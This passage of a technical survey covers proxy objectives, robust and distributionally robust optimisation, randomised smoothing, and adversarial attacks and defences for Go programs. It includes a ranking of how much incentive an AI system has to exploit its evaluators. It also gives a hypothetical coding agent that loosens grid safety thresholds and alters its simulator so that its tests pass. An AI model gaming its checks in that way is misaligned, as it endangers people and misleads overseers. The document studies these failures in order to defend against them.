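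Another objection is that an agent that searches less may lose in the market to a rival's agent that searches as hard as it can. Defenders of weaker search doubt this, because exhaustive search wastes effort on both finding deceptive plans and guarding against them, and it makes the optimiser's curse worse. No experiment has settled the matter. It is also unclear how to train an agent to pursue the goal itself, since developers have to use some measurable signal during training too.

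### Which systems have a reason to exploit their evaluators?

Most plans for making an advanced AI system safe rely on helper systems that train or check it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) rates the ability and incentive the main system would have to exploit these helpers.

| Method | Ability to exploit | Incentive to exploit | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
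| Training on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Using AI systems to help people supervise | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating people | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Improving an imitator by letting it consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing a system with testing or transparency tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The ratings are subjective. The incentive is strong where training directly rewards the main system for a good verdict from its helper. Imitation is safer because the system only has to match examples, but it reaches only about human performance. Auditing carries less risk because its results don't train the system. Developers still introduce some selection if they use the audit to decide which training runs to abandon or which settings to change.

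The table is consistent with the view of exhaustive search's critics that incentives matter. But FAR.AI doesn't expect better evaluators to arrive in time. It knew of no machine-learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack, and it cites the adversary that beat KataGo as evidence that superhuman skill doesn't make a system robust. It gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they would do so afterwards and a 35% chance that they never would. By "solve" it meant only that attackers could not in practice cause a catastrophe. It therefore favours research into methods that still work when the helpers have flaws.

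### When a fixed objective leads to catastrophe

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a mathematical argument for restricting capable agents. They consider objectives that depend only on outcomes, which they call *consequentialist*. In their model, a designer specifies a proxy objective of this kind before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns exactly which outcomes each policy could produce and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

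Marklund and colleagues compare the agent's true performance with two baselines. An *uninformed policy* uses no knowledge of the environment or of what the designer wants. A robot running an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. An *uninformed objective* is an arbitrary goal that a fully capable agent pursues. A superintelligent robot that maximised a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world to do so. They assume that the uninformed objective leads to far worse performance than the uninformed policy, and call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two.

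Their main theorem concerns how much information about the designer's wishes a proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe. In a simplified case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, and one in a billion turns out to be attainable, but the designer cannot predict which. We can sort the outcomes at random into a billion groups, only one of which the agent will be able to reach. The agent picks the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score. A random pick would be safe once in 1,000 times, so to make the pick safe half the time, the proxy needs about 4 bits of information for each group. Since any group could be the attainable one, the total is 4 billion bits. In symbols,

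information ≥ (1/p) · D(v, s),

where p is the probability that an outcome is attainable, v is the desired rate of safe choices, s is the share of outcomes that are safe, and D is the KL divergence between two-outcome distributions with these probabilities. The proof uses the same data-processing inequality as the KL bound above.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the risk with a coding agent that maintains software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards few outages and good results in simulated tests. A very capable agent might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent that made random edits would be unlikely to get any change accepted.

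They overstate what the theorem requires when they suggest that specifying a single outcome for such an agent might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might need millions or billions of times as much. Finding *some* safe outcome takes far less information than describing a particular one in full. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, about 10 bits are enough. The 4 billion bits in the example above are 500 megabytes, which is not prohibitive for a system trained on large amounts of text, although much of that text may have no bearing on the designer's wishes. The requirement would reach terabytes per group only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare.

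### Which assumptions carry the result

The most important assumption is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so you learn nothing about similar outcomes from finding that one is bad. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences don't fit this assumption, and they prove a version in which outcomes fall into known clusters, with the same reward throughout each cluster. That version depends on the probability that a cluster, rather than a single outcome, is attainable.

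They argue that this hardly changes the result, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. In the extreme case, either every outcome in a cluster is attainable or none is, and the factor of a billion remains. But suppose each outcome has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. A cluster of ten billion outcomes would then have a 99.995% chance of containing at least one attainable outcome, and the factor would fall from a billion to about 1. Whether a safe objective needs a prohibitive amount of information therefore depends on how preferences and possibilities cluster in the real world, which we cannot learn from the theorem.

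The theorem also assumes that knowing whether an outcome is attainable tells us nothing about its value. If most of the outcomes a capable agent could reach were acceptable, a less informative proxy might be enough. The theorem further assumes that the agent maximises the proxy exactly, with full knowledge of its environment, and that the proxy never changes.

Their most constructive result, which they call *Goldilocks' law*, comes from dropping exact maximisation. They start from the best uninformed policies and add a KL penalty for moving away from them. However few bits of information the designer can provide, some combination of proxy and optimisation strength does better than every uninformed policy. The only condition is that some of the starting policies sometimes turn out better than others.

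The reason is the same as in the earlier three-output example, where mild reweighting helped and strong reweighting hurt. While the reweighting is weak, the average true value rises at a rate equal to the covariance between the proxy and the true value over the starting policies, so a little optimisation helps whenever that covariance is positive. The theorem shows that a suitable strength exists, but not how to find it or how large the benefit is.

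Marklund and colleagues see early stopping and penalties for departing from a base policy as practical ways to constrain an agent, but both limit the good it can do. They suggest instead that the agent keep learning what people want while it acts, for example by asking about outcomes it is unsure of. The designer would then no longer have to anticipate every attainable outcome. They leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe, and whether their argument applies to systems whose training has ended, since such systems may not be maximising any objective.

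## Optimising for the worst case and smoothing exceptions away

Limiting how far an optimiser may move does not correct the errors in its objective. Worst-case optimisation deals with these errors by scoring each decision on its worst result over a stated set of possibilities, so an exception in that set counts in full, however improbable it is. Smoothing blurs a decision or a score with random noise, so exceptions too small to affect an average no longer affect the optimiser either.

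### Robust optimisation

*Robust optimisation* describes what the decision-maker doesn't know with an *uncertainty set* U instead of a probability distribution. U contains every value that the unknown quantities u might take. The aim is to find the decision x whose worst outcome over this set is best:

min over x of [ max over u in U of cost(x, u) ].

Constraints must likewise hold for every u in U. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010) point out in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* that a continuous uncertainty set turns a single constraint into infinitely many.

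For a linear constraint, one inequality can replace them all. Suppose a plan must satisfy a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b, and each true coefficient may lie up to δᵢ above or below aᵢ. An error in coefficient i raises the left side by at most δᵢ|xᵢ|, which happens when the error is as large as possible and has the same sign as xᵢ. The coefficients vary separately, so all of them can do this at once. The plan is therefore safe for every possible set of coefficients exactly when

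a·x + Σ δᵢ|xᵢ| ≤ b.

The earlier paint plant had to satisfy x + 2y ≤ 8 for machine time and 3x + y ≤ 9 for labour. Suppose the labour figures are exact but the machine times may be off by 10%, so that δ is 0.1 for x and 0.2 for y. The machine constraint becomes 1.1x + 2.2y ≤ 8, and the best plan moves from (2, 3) to about (2.15, 2.56). Output falls from 5 tonnes to 4.71.

This assumes every coefficient could be at its worst at once. Bertsimas and Sim's *budget of uncertainty* assumes instead that at most Γ coefficients in a constraint deviate from their expected values. With Γ = 1, the plant only needs to add the larger of 0.1x and 0.2y to its expected machine time, and can make 4.79 tonnes.

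In large problems, the budget can cover a much smaller share of the coefficients. If N coefficients have independent errors with symmetric distributions, a plan that is safe for a budget of Γ breaks the constraint with probability at most e^(−Γ²/(2N)). For 100 coefficients, a budget of 53 brings this bound below one in a million. For 10,000 coefficients, a budget of 526, or about 5% of them, is enough. But the bound requires the errors to be independent, so a plan with a budget of 53 may fail if a miscalibrated meter raises all 100 coefficients together.

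According to Bertsimas and colleagues, robust linear programs are tractable for most uncertainty sets used in practice, but other problems can become much harder when made robust. A computer can quickly find the shortest route through a network, but finding the route with the smallest worst-case length across two scenarios is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for all cases. With a budget of uncertainty, the robust problem can be solved by solving at most n + 1 ordinary shortest-route problems, where n is the number of uncertain costs.

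### The maximum has to cover every point

Suppose a decision costs 1 for every u between 0 and 1 except u = 0.5, where it costs 100. The essential supremum of the cost is 1, so minimising it favours this decision over one that always costs 2. That choice is good if u is drawn at random from a continuous distribution, but terrible if an opponent picks u or if 0.5 is a machine's default setting. A worst-case guarantee therefore needs the ordinary maximum over U.

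The two agree for the linear constraint above, because the left side is a continuous function of the coefficients, but they can differ if U contains isolated points. For example, a planner might include the normal range of 0.9 to 1.1 machine hours per tonne, plus a single value of 3 hours for days when a part has failed. Random draws from the normal range will never produce the 3. Even within the normal range, a plan that satisfies a large random sample of the constraints probably violates few of the rest, but may still violate some.

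### Checking a grid of points

A computer can evaluate a function only at finitely many points, so a check that covers every point needs an assumption about how the function behaves between them. The usual assumption is a *Lipschitz* limit, which says that the function changes by at most L per unit of distance. On a line, every point is within h/2 of the nearest point on a grid with spacing h, so the function's highest value can exceed its highest value on the grid by at most Lh/2.

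Suppose we check a proxy's error this way and find that it is at most 0.01 at every grid point. If L is 1 and the spacing is 0.01, the error is at most 0.015 everywhere. By the earlier argument, maximising the proxy then causes a regret of at most 0.03.

In d dimensions, the greatest distance from any point to the nearest grid point is h√d/2. For a spacing of h = 0.01 in 10 dimensions, this is only 0.016, but the grid has about 10²⁰ points. A computer that checked a billion points per second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all.

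A null-set exception violates the Lipschitz assumption. At the earlier trap, the true value falls from almost 1 to −100 over an arbitrarily short distance, so no finite L is large enough. A continuous spike one billionth wide and 50 high has a finite L of about 10¹¹, but keeping the possible error between grid points below 1 would take about 50 billion points on a single line. The tester must also know L in advance. Estimating it from the slopes between sampled points would almost certainly miss the spike and give a value near 1.

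### Adding noise to a decision or a score

Adding noise to the decision can protect against the trap at x = 1. Suppose the optimiser chooses x but the system acts on x + e, where e is random and has a probability density, such as a Gaussian. Then x + e also has a density, so the probability that it lands in any given null set is zero. For instance, the optimiser could choose x between 0.001 and 0.999, and the system could add uniform noise between −0.001 and 0.001. The optimiser picks 0.999, the average true value is 0.999, and the probability of hitting the trap is zero.

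Gaussian noise sometimes pushes an action past 1. If the program moves such actions back to exactly 1, the trap returns, because an optimiser that chose x = 1 would then hit it half the time.

This kind of noise protects against merely rare exceptions by limiting the density ratio. Uniform noise of total width 0.002 makes no point on the interval more than 500 times likelier than under the uniform distribution, so the system lands on an exception one billionth wide at most once in two million actions. With noise of the same width in each of 10 dimensions, the limit on the ratio is 500¹⁰, or about 10²⁷, which is far too high to help.

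The spike at x = 0.2 is an error in the proxy, and the remedy is to smooth the proxy by replacing P(x) with its average E[P(x + e)]. A null set contributes nothing to that average, so the spike disappears completely. Smoothing the proxy does not help with the trap, where the proxy is already smooth and the true value drops suddenly.

Combining the two gives a guarantee for both. If the proxy P and the true value V agree almost everywhere, then

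E[P(x + e)] = E[V(x + e)] for every x.

An optimiser that maximises the smoothed proxy and then acts with the same noise gets, on average, exactly the true value it expects. It loses precision, though, because the noise also rules out good options that work only at one exact setting.

Averaging shrinks a rare exception of positive size but does not remove it. The billionth-wide spike of height 50 adds only 0.000025 to the smoothed score, but a spike of the same width and height ten billion would add 5,000 and still produce the highest score. Taking a majority vote over noisy copies instead of an average makes the height irrelevant, but a vote also fails where the exception is wide compared with the noise. In 10 dimensions, a cube with sides of 0.1 has a probability of one in ten billion under the uniform distribution. Yet a point at its centre stays inside the cube more than 99.999% of the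 time when we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each direction.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn such a vote into a guarantee for image classifiers. Their smoothed classifier returns the class that a base network gives most often to noisy copies of an image. Let σ be the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, p_A the probability of the most common class and p_B that of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every image within a distance of

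R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. With two classes, this simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.5 and p_A is 0.99, the certified distance is 1.16.

The proof for two classes bounds how much an attacker could lower p_A by moving the image a distance r. In the worst case, the base network's boundary is flat and at right angles to the move, and p_A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). This stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The proof assumes nothing about the base network, and Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger distance can be guaranteed without assumptions about it.

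They also observe that the certified distance becomes infinite only if the base network gives the same class almost everywhere. So a property that holds almost everywhere for the base network holds everywhere for the smoothed one. In exact arithmetic, smoothing would even repair Tanay and Griffin's imagined classifier, which told positive numbers from negative ones but was wrong at every fraction. The smoothed version would be right at every number except 0, which is neither positive nor negative.

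For real networks, the noise lowers accuracy. Cohen and colleagues measured this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

| Certified distance | Noise level σ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

A distance of 1.0 is small. It is enough to change one pixel by 255 brightness levels or 1,000 pixels by 8.

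The probabilities p_A and p_B have no simple formula, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. This took 110 seconds per image, and each certificate had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Larger distances quickly become impractical to certify, because a finite sample can't prove that a probability is extremely close to 1. Even if the base network gives the same class every time, their formula requires about 220,000 copies to certify a distance of 4σ, and about 7 billion for 6σ.

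The certificate also guarantees only that the answer will not change nearby, so the answer may still be wrong. The 49% in the table is a share of test images, so it applies to random draws from a reference distribution. An optimiser that can submit any input may still find one where the smoothed classifier is wrong throughout the neighbourhood, as it is at the centre of the cube.

Smoothing can also create errors. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2019) describes two classes that fill separate discs of radius 1. The base classifier gives the first label inside the left disc and the second label everywhere else, so it makes no errors. But noise with σ = 1.5 moves even a point at the centre of the left disc outside it 80% of the time. The smoothed classifier therefore gives everything the second label and is wrong half the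 time.

Smoothing can spread a rare error even if the vote counts only points that the data distribution can produce. Głuch and Urbanke show this with an example in which many sparser clusters with the correct label surround a small, dense cluster with the wrong one. The dense cluster outvotes each of its neighbours, so smoothing raises the error rate from at most e^(−0.01d) in d dimensions to at least 25%. In 1,000 dimensions, the rate before smoothing is less than 1 in 20,000.

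One proposed method divides the space into small cells with random boundaries and takes a separate vote in each. If the classes are far enough apart, this at most doubles the error rate, but the distance it can guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/d. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes other methods that vary the noise by direction.

### Verifying every point in a region

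Verification calculates bounds that hold throughout a region, without sampling or grids. A simple method passes intervals through a network one layer at a time. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|. When x is between −1 and 1, each term lies between 0 and 1, so the method gives an upper bound of 2 for the sum. This bound is loose, because the two terms are never positive together and the true maximum is 1. But it is valid at every point, including those in any null set.

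Splitting the region at x = 0 fixes this. In each half, one term is always 0, and the method gives the correct maximum of 1. But a network with k such units can need up to 2ᵏ cases. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that exact methods had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 units, and that even those networks had to be trained in a way that limited what they could represent.

A Lipschitz limit for the whole network takes less computation. Multiplying the layers' limits gives a valid value of L, but if each of 20 layers can at most double a distance, L is about a million, even if no input makes every layer double it at once. A verifier must also account for rounding in the deployed program. The attack by Szász and colleagues (2025) exploited this rounding, and the 2026 work on floating-point certification addresses it.

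### Planning for the worst case over many steps

In a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of reinforcement learning, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A *robust* Markov decision process replaces these probabilities with a set U(s, a) of possible ones for each state s and action a. The value of a state under the best worst-case policy satisfies

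V(s) = max over a of min over p in U(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′)V(s′) ],

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. This is the ordinary Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state through the values of its successors, with a minimum added.

Suppose a machine earns 2 per step when run fast, 1.2 when run slowly, and nothing once it has broken down. At the slow speed it breaks down with probability 1% per step. At the fast speed the best estimate is 3%, but the true rate could be anything from 1% to 10%. With γ = 0.9, running fast is worth 2/(1 − 0.9 × 0.97), or 15.7, under the best estimate, while running slowly is worth 11.0. At the worst breakdown rate, running fast is worth only 10.5, so the robust policy runs the machine slowly.

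A computer can solve the equation by guessing values and repeatedly applying the right side to them, because each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The method assumes that the worst case can occur independently for every state and action, which may be too pessimistic. If a strike will delay either the first or the second leg of a journey by 10 hours, but not both, the planner will still allow for a 20-hour delay.

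Rewards can be uncertain too. In the earlier example with twenty moves, if the designer lets the reward in the faulty state range from 0 to 1, the value the proxy gives it, a robust agent values the state at 0 and keeps playing normally. But this only works if the designer suspects that the reward in this state might be wrong.

### Adversarial training and the Go defences

Nobody can solve the robust Bellman equation exactly for a game the size of Go, or calculate the worst input for a large network. *Adversarial training* therefore approximates the inner maximum with a search. For a classifier with parameters θ, the aim is to minimise

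E[ max over δ with size at most ε of loss(θ, x + δ) ].

The average is over training examples, and the search is for the alteration δ that increases the loss most. The search can miss harmful alterations, and Cohen and colleagues note that stronger attacks later broke many defences of this kind.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to protect Go programs against the ring attack that Wang and colleagues had discovered. Go should be a favourable case, since the programs are far better than people, attackers can only make legal moves, and even novices can learn to counter the attack. They tested three defences:

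- Training on **hand-made positions**, which KataGo's developers had been doing since December 2022.
- **Repeated rounds** of attack and defence. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The adversary took part in 18% of KataGo's training games, and the rest were self-play.
- **A different kind of network**. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and this might have caused the weakness. They trained a new program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

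Each defended program lost to newly trained attackers:

| Defence | Attack | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
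| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

They estimate that KataGo is superhuman once it searches 64 positions per move. The gift attack tricks it into giving away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating the board stops it from recapturing. This attack needed 6% as much computing power as KataGo's own training, and the separately trained adversary in the fifth row needed less than 5%.

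The defences did make attacks harder. That adversary's win rate fell to 4% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions, and training the adversary further did not help. After nine rounds, KataGo could also beat every earlier adversary. It had learned to counter the attacks it had met, but each new adversary found another variant of the ring. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against, so KataGo had apparently not learned what they have in common.

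The transformer result rules out convolution as the cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training instead. At 512 positions per move, the transformer program lost 2.5% of its games even to Wang and colleagues' original adversary, which had never trained against it.

They suggest training against a much larger collection of attacks. This would require ways to find attacks with less computing power, since attacking took 18 times as much as defending in the repeated rounds. They also suggest methods that train against a whole population of strategies. In later work on other games, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that two such methods, League and PSRO, can make policies harder to exploit than training a single player does. But a newly trained exploiter eventually beat the policies from every method it tested more than half the time.

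Testing a defence against a standard set of attacks can also be misleading. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences for reinforcement-learning agents against the same 432 attackers, which differed only in their training settings. Few of the strongest 5% of attackers against one defence were also among the strongest 5% against another. So a defence that survives the attacks that broke its predecessor may still be weak against others.

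### Too much caution, or the wrong set

Critics of worst-case methods object that planning for the worst wastes opportunities. The sacrifice is sometimes small, as it was in Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's linear programs. In a financial example from Bertsimas and colleagues, an investor divides money between 10 assets based on 300 monthly returns. Portfolios that exactly minimised the probability of a loss were at best 2–3% less likely to make one than those from the two better robust methods. When the researchers randomly changed the returns by up to 2%, one of the robust methods always beat the exact one. The third robust method gave overly cautious portfolios on the original data, but the changes hardly affected them.

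Optimising for the worst case can also sacrifice too much if the set of possibilities includes absurd ones. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a cooperative game in which players collect coins. An unrestricted adversary reduced every agent's reward to zero by refusing to collect any, which revealed nothing about the agents' own weaknesses. The paper's method instead requires the adversary to play in a way that would make sense with some possible partner. Adversaries restricted in this way found real weaknesses, and agents that trained against them became more robust.

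A set that is too small is the more serious problem, because the guarantee does not extend beyond it. The budget of uncertainty has been popular in practice, and *Robust Combinatorial Optimization Problems Under Budgeted Interdiction Uncertainty* (2023) lists uses from grape harvesting to furniture production. But researchers usually treat the ranges and the budget as known. *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) aims to derive them from data instead.

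Data can correct a badly guessed range, but they seldom contain rare exceptions. If a coefficient's range runs from the smallest to the largest of 1,000 past values, the next value has about a 0.2% chance of falling outside it. With 100 independent coefficients, there is an 18% chance that at least one will fall outside its range.

The optimiser also tends to use all the room that the set allows. The robust plan for the paint plant is again a corner, with no time to spare if the machine times are 10% too low. If they are 11% too low, the plan exceeds the available time by 0.9%, which the plant may tolerate. In Go, though, a slightly different ring was enough to lose the whole game.

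## Protecting against a set of distributions

Worst-case planning ignores probabilities, while ordinary planning trusts a single distribution. *Distributionally robust optimisation* lies between the two. The planner specifies a set 𝒫 of distributions, called the *ambiguity set*, and picks the decision d whose average loss is smallest under the worst of them:

min over d of [ max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[loss(d, X)] ].

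If 𝒫 contains only the reference distribution, the problem is ordinary minimisation of the average loss. If 𝒫 contains every distribution on the possible outcomes, it becomes robust optimisation, because one of those distributions puts all its probability on the worst outcome. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea of protecting against a set of distributions to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on how much stock to order when the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand.

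Between these two extremes, the choice of set decides whether an exception of probability zero counts at all.

### One exceptional point

Suppose X is uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference distribution. Decision A has a loss of 1,000 at X = 0.5 and 0 everywhere else. Decision B always has a loss of 5. A's average loss is 0, so an ordinary planner chooses A.

One common ambiguity set is a *KL ball*, which contains every distribution whose KL divergence from the reference is at most some radius. A distribution with finite KL divergence from the reference gives null exceptions probability 0, so A's worst average loss is 0 however large the radius. The same is true of a chi-squared ball.

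The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Within a ball of radius δ, an imagined opponent can move a fraction δ of the probability anywhere, including onto the single point 0.5. A's worst average loss is then 1,000δ. With δ = 0.01 this is 10, so the planner switches to B.

Many papers require every distribution in the set to be absolutely continuous with respect to the reference. The worst case then depends only on a tail average and the essential supremum of the loss, and A's worst average loss returns to 0. A planner who wants protection against null exceptions should therefore check whether a software package imposes this condition.

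The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence matters. If the planner limits KL(reference‖P) instead of KL(P‖reference), P can put probability a on the exceptional point with a divergence of only −log(1 − a). With a radius of 0.01, A's worst average loss is then 1,000(1 − e^(−0.01)), or about 9.95.

### Moving probability a short way

The *Wasserstein distance* takes into account how far probability has to move. If we picture two distributions as piles of sand, the distance between them is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand times how far it moves.

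With a budget of ρ, the opponent's best plan is to move the probability closest to 0.5 onto that point. Moving everything within a distance h on both sides shifts a probability of 2h and costs

2 ∫₀ʰ s ds = h².

The budget therefore allows h = √ρ, and A's worst average loss is 1,000 × 2√ρ = 2,000√ρ. For ρ = 10⁻⁴, the opponent moves everything that lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and the loss is 20.

A duality argument confirms that no other plan does better. Suppose the opponent pays a price λ per unit of work. Moving probability from x to 0.5 is worthwhile only if the gain of 1,000 exceeds λ|x − 0.5|, so for every positive λ large enough that these points lie inside the interval,

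worst loss ≤ λρ + E[max(1,000 − λ|X − 0.5|, 0)] = λρ + 1,000,000/λ.

The right side is smallest at λ = 1,000/√ρ, where it equals 2,000√ρ. The formula holds up to ρ = 0.25, where the opponent can move all the probability onto 0.5 and the loss reaches 1,000.

In many dimensions, the same budget gives much less protection against an isolated point, because very little probability lies near it. If X is uniform on a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and the exception is at the centre, ρ = 10⁻⁴ gives a worst average loss of about 0.27 instead of 20.

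A variant limits how far each bit of probability may move, instead of the total work. With a limit of r, the opponent can move all the probability within r of the exception onto it, for a loss of 2,000r. Kuhn and colleagues show that the worst average loss under this variant equals the average of the worst loss within r of each reference point. Adversarial training tries to minimise this average.

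### The average over the worst cases

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at the 99% level is the average loss over the worst 1% of cases. It is also the highest average loss under any distribution in an ambiguity set, which here contains all distributions that make no outcome more than 100 times as likely as the reference distribution does. The most harmful of these multiplies the probability of the worst 1% by 100 and gives everything else probability zero. In general, CVaR at level α corresponds to capping the density ratio at M = 1/(1 − α).

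Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula that makes CVaR convenient to minimise:

CVaR_α(L) = min over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/(1 − α) }.

To see why it works, take any threshold t and any distribution Q that respects the cap M. Then

E_Q[L] ≤ t + E_Q[max(L − t, 0)] ≤ t + M · E[max(L − t, 0)],

where the last average is under the reference distribution. The right side is therefore an upper bound for every t. If exactly a fraction 1 − α of the losses exceed t, the most harmful Q reaches the bound. The formula replaces a search over distributions with a search over one number.

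For decision A, setting t = 0 gives a CVaR of 0 at every level below 100%. A density-ratio cap ignores null exceptions, so CVaR does too.

Now suppose A's loss is 1,000 on a stretch of length 0.001 centred on 0.5. The average loss is 1. At the 99% level, the stretch makes up a tenth of the worst 1% of cases, so CVaR is 100. At the 99.9% level, the stretch makes up all of the worst 0.1%, so CVaR is 1,000.

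This gives a bound for optimisers too. Keeping the best of n draws makes no option more than n times as likely as before, so the average loss of the chosen option is at most the CVaR at level 1 − 1/n. If one in 1,000 replies causes a loss of 1,000 and a reward model scores those replies highest, the best of 100 replies has an average loss of 95, against a bound of 100. The best of 1,000 has an average loss of 632, against a bound of 1,000. The earlier bound for quantilisers, the cap times the average loss, is the same in both cases. But for n = 10,000 it would be 10,000, while CVaR never exceeds the largest loss, which is 1,000 here.

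An agent that acts over many steps needs a far stricter level. In the earlier example of twenty moves, reaching the faulty state multiplied the probability of a sequence by 2²⁰, so the planner would have to use the average over the worst millionth of episodes.

### Null and rare exceptions compared

The table shows decision A's worst average loss when the loss of 1,000 occurs at one point, at every fraction, or on the stretch of length 0.001.

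| Ambiguity set | Only at 0.5 | At every fraction | Stretch of length 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform distribution only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Density ratio at most 100 (CVaR at 99%) | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Density ratio at most 1,000 (CVaR at 99.9%) | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| KL divergence at most 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 8.2 |
| Reversed KL divergence at most 0.01 | 9.95 | 9.95 | 13.5 |
| Total variation at most 0.01 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
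| Wasserstein distance at most 0.0001 | 20 | 1,000 | 21 |
| Same mean and variance as the uniform | 667 | 1,000 | 667 |
| Every distribution | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The radii are on different scales, so a larger number does not mean that one type of set is more cautious than another. The columns show what each type is sensitive to. Wasserstein balls treat a point and a short stretch around it almost alike, but are extremely sensitive to a dense null set such as the fractions. Every number has a fraction arbitrarily close to it, so the opponent can put all the probability on fractions by moving it a tiny distance. Total variation ignores distance and gives 10 in both cases.

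The zeros depend on X being an exact real number. If X instead takes each of 2³² equally likely values, one of which is 0.5, A's worst average loss over the KL ball of radius 0.01 is about 0.72, while its CVaR at 99% is only 0.00002.

The row for the mean and variance shows how weak such information can be. A distribution that puts probability 2/3 on 0.5 and 1/6 on each end has the same mean and variance as the uniform distribution, so it would stay in the set even if more data determined both moments exactly.

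### Guarantees and the choice of radius

The main guarantee is that if the true distribution belongs to the ambiguity set, the true average loss of any decision is at most its worst average loss over the set. This holds for every decision at once, so it still holds for the one the planner selects. If the planner builds the set from data by a method that captures the true distribution 95% of the time, the guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

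Distributionally robust optimisation is a remedy for the optimiser's curse, which Kuhn and colleagues give as one reason the field exists. However, its guarantee covers only the average loss. Even if the highest average loss across the set of distributions is 20, there can still be a 2% chance of losing 1,000.

Planners usually centre the set on the *empirical distribution*, which gives each of N observations a probability of 1/N. A KL ball around it contains only distributions over those N observations. If the exception has a probability of one in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 observations has a 37% chance of not including it. When the sample doesn't include it, the worst average loss over the KL ball is 0 at any radius, and CVaR is also 0 at any level.

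A Wasserstein ball can include distributions that give probability to outcomes nobody has observed. But to include the true distribution, its radius must be at least the distance between the empirical distribution and the true one. For 1,000 draws from the uniform distribution on the interval, this distance averages about 0.01. In a ball of that radius around the uniform distribution, decision A has a worst average loss of about 200. The distance falls in proportion to 1/√N, so a radius of 0.0001 would require about ten million observations.

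In ten dimensions, the distance between 1,000 observations and the uniform distribution on the cube is at least 0.41, because a typical point lies at least that far from the nearest observation. A million observations reduce this lower bound only to 0.2. A radius that guarantees coverage can therefore be too large to give useful decisions. In one study that Kuhn and colleagues describe, as the Wasserstein radius grows without limit, the investor ends up dividing the money equally among all assets, regardless of the data.

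The guarantee can be easier to obtain for smooth losses. Kuhn and colleagues credit Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2018) with discovering a link between Wasserstein robustness and penalties on a loss function's slope. If the loss is convex on the whole space and changes by at most L per unit of distance, the worst average loss is exactly the ordinary average plus ρL. The planner can then limit this increase by choosing decisions with a small L. Decision A's loss jumps, so it has no finite L and required the direct calculation above.

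When there are finitely many possible outcomes, the set defined by the reversed KL divergence consists of all distributions that make the data sufficiently likely. Suppose 1,000 observations contain no exception, and the planner keeps every distribution that makes the data at least 5% as likely as the best-fitting one does. By the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule for random testing, the exception can then have a probability of at most 0.3%. If the exception causes a loss of 1,000, the worst average loss is 3.

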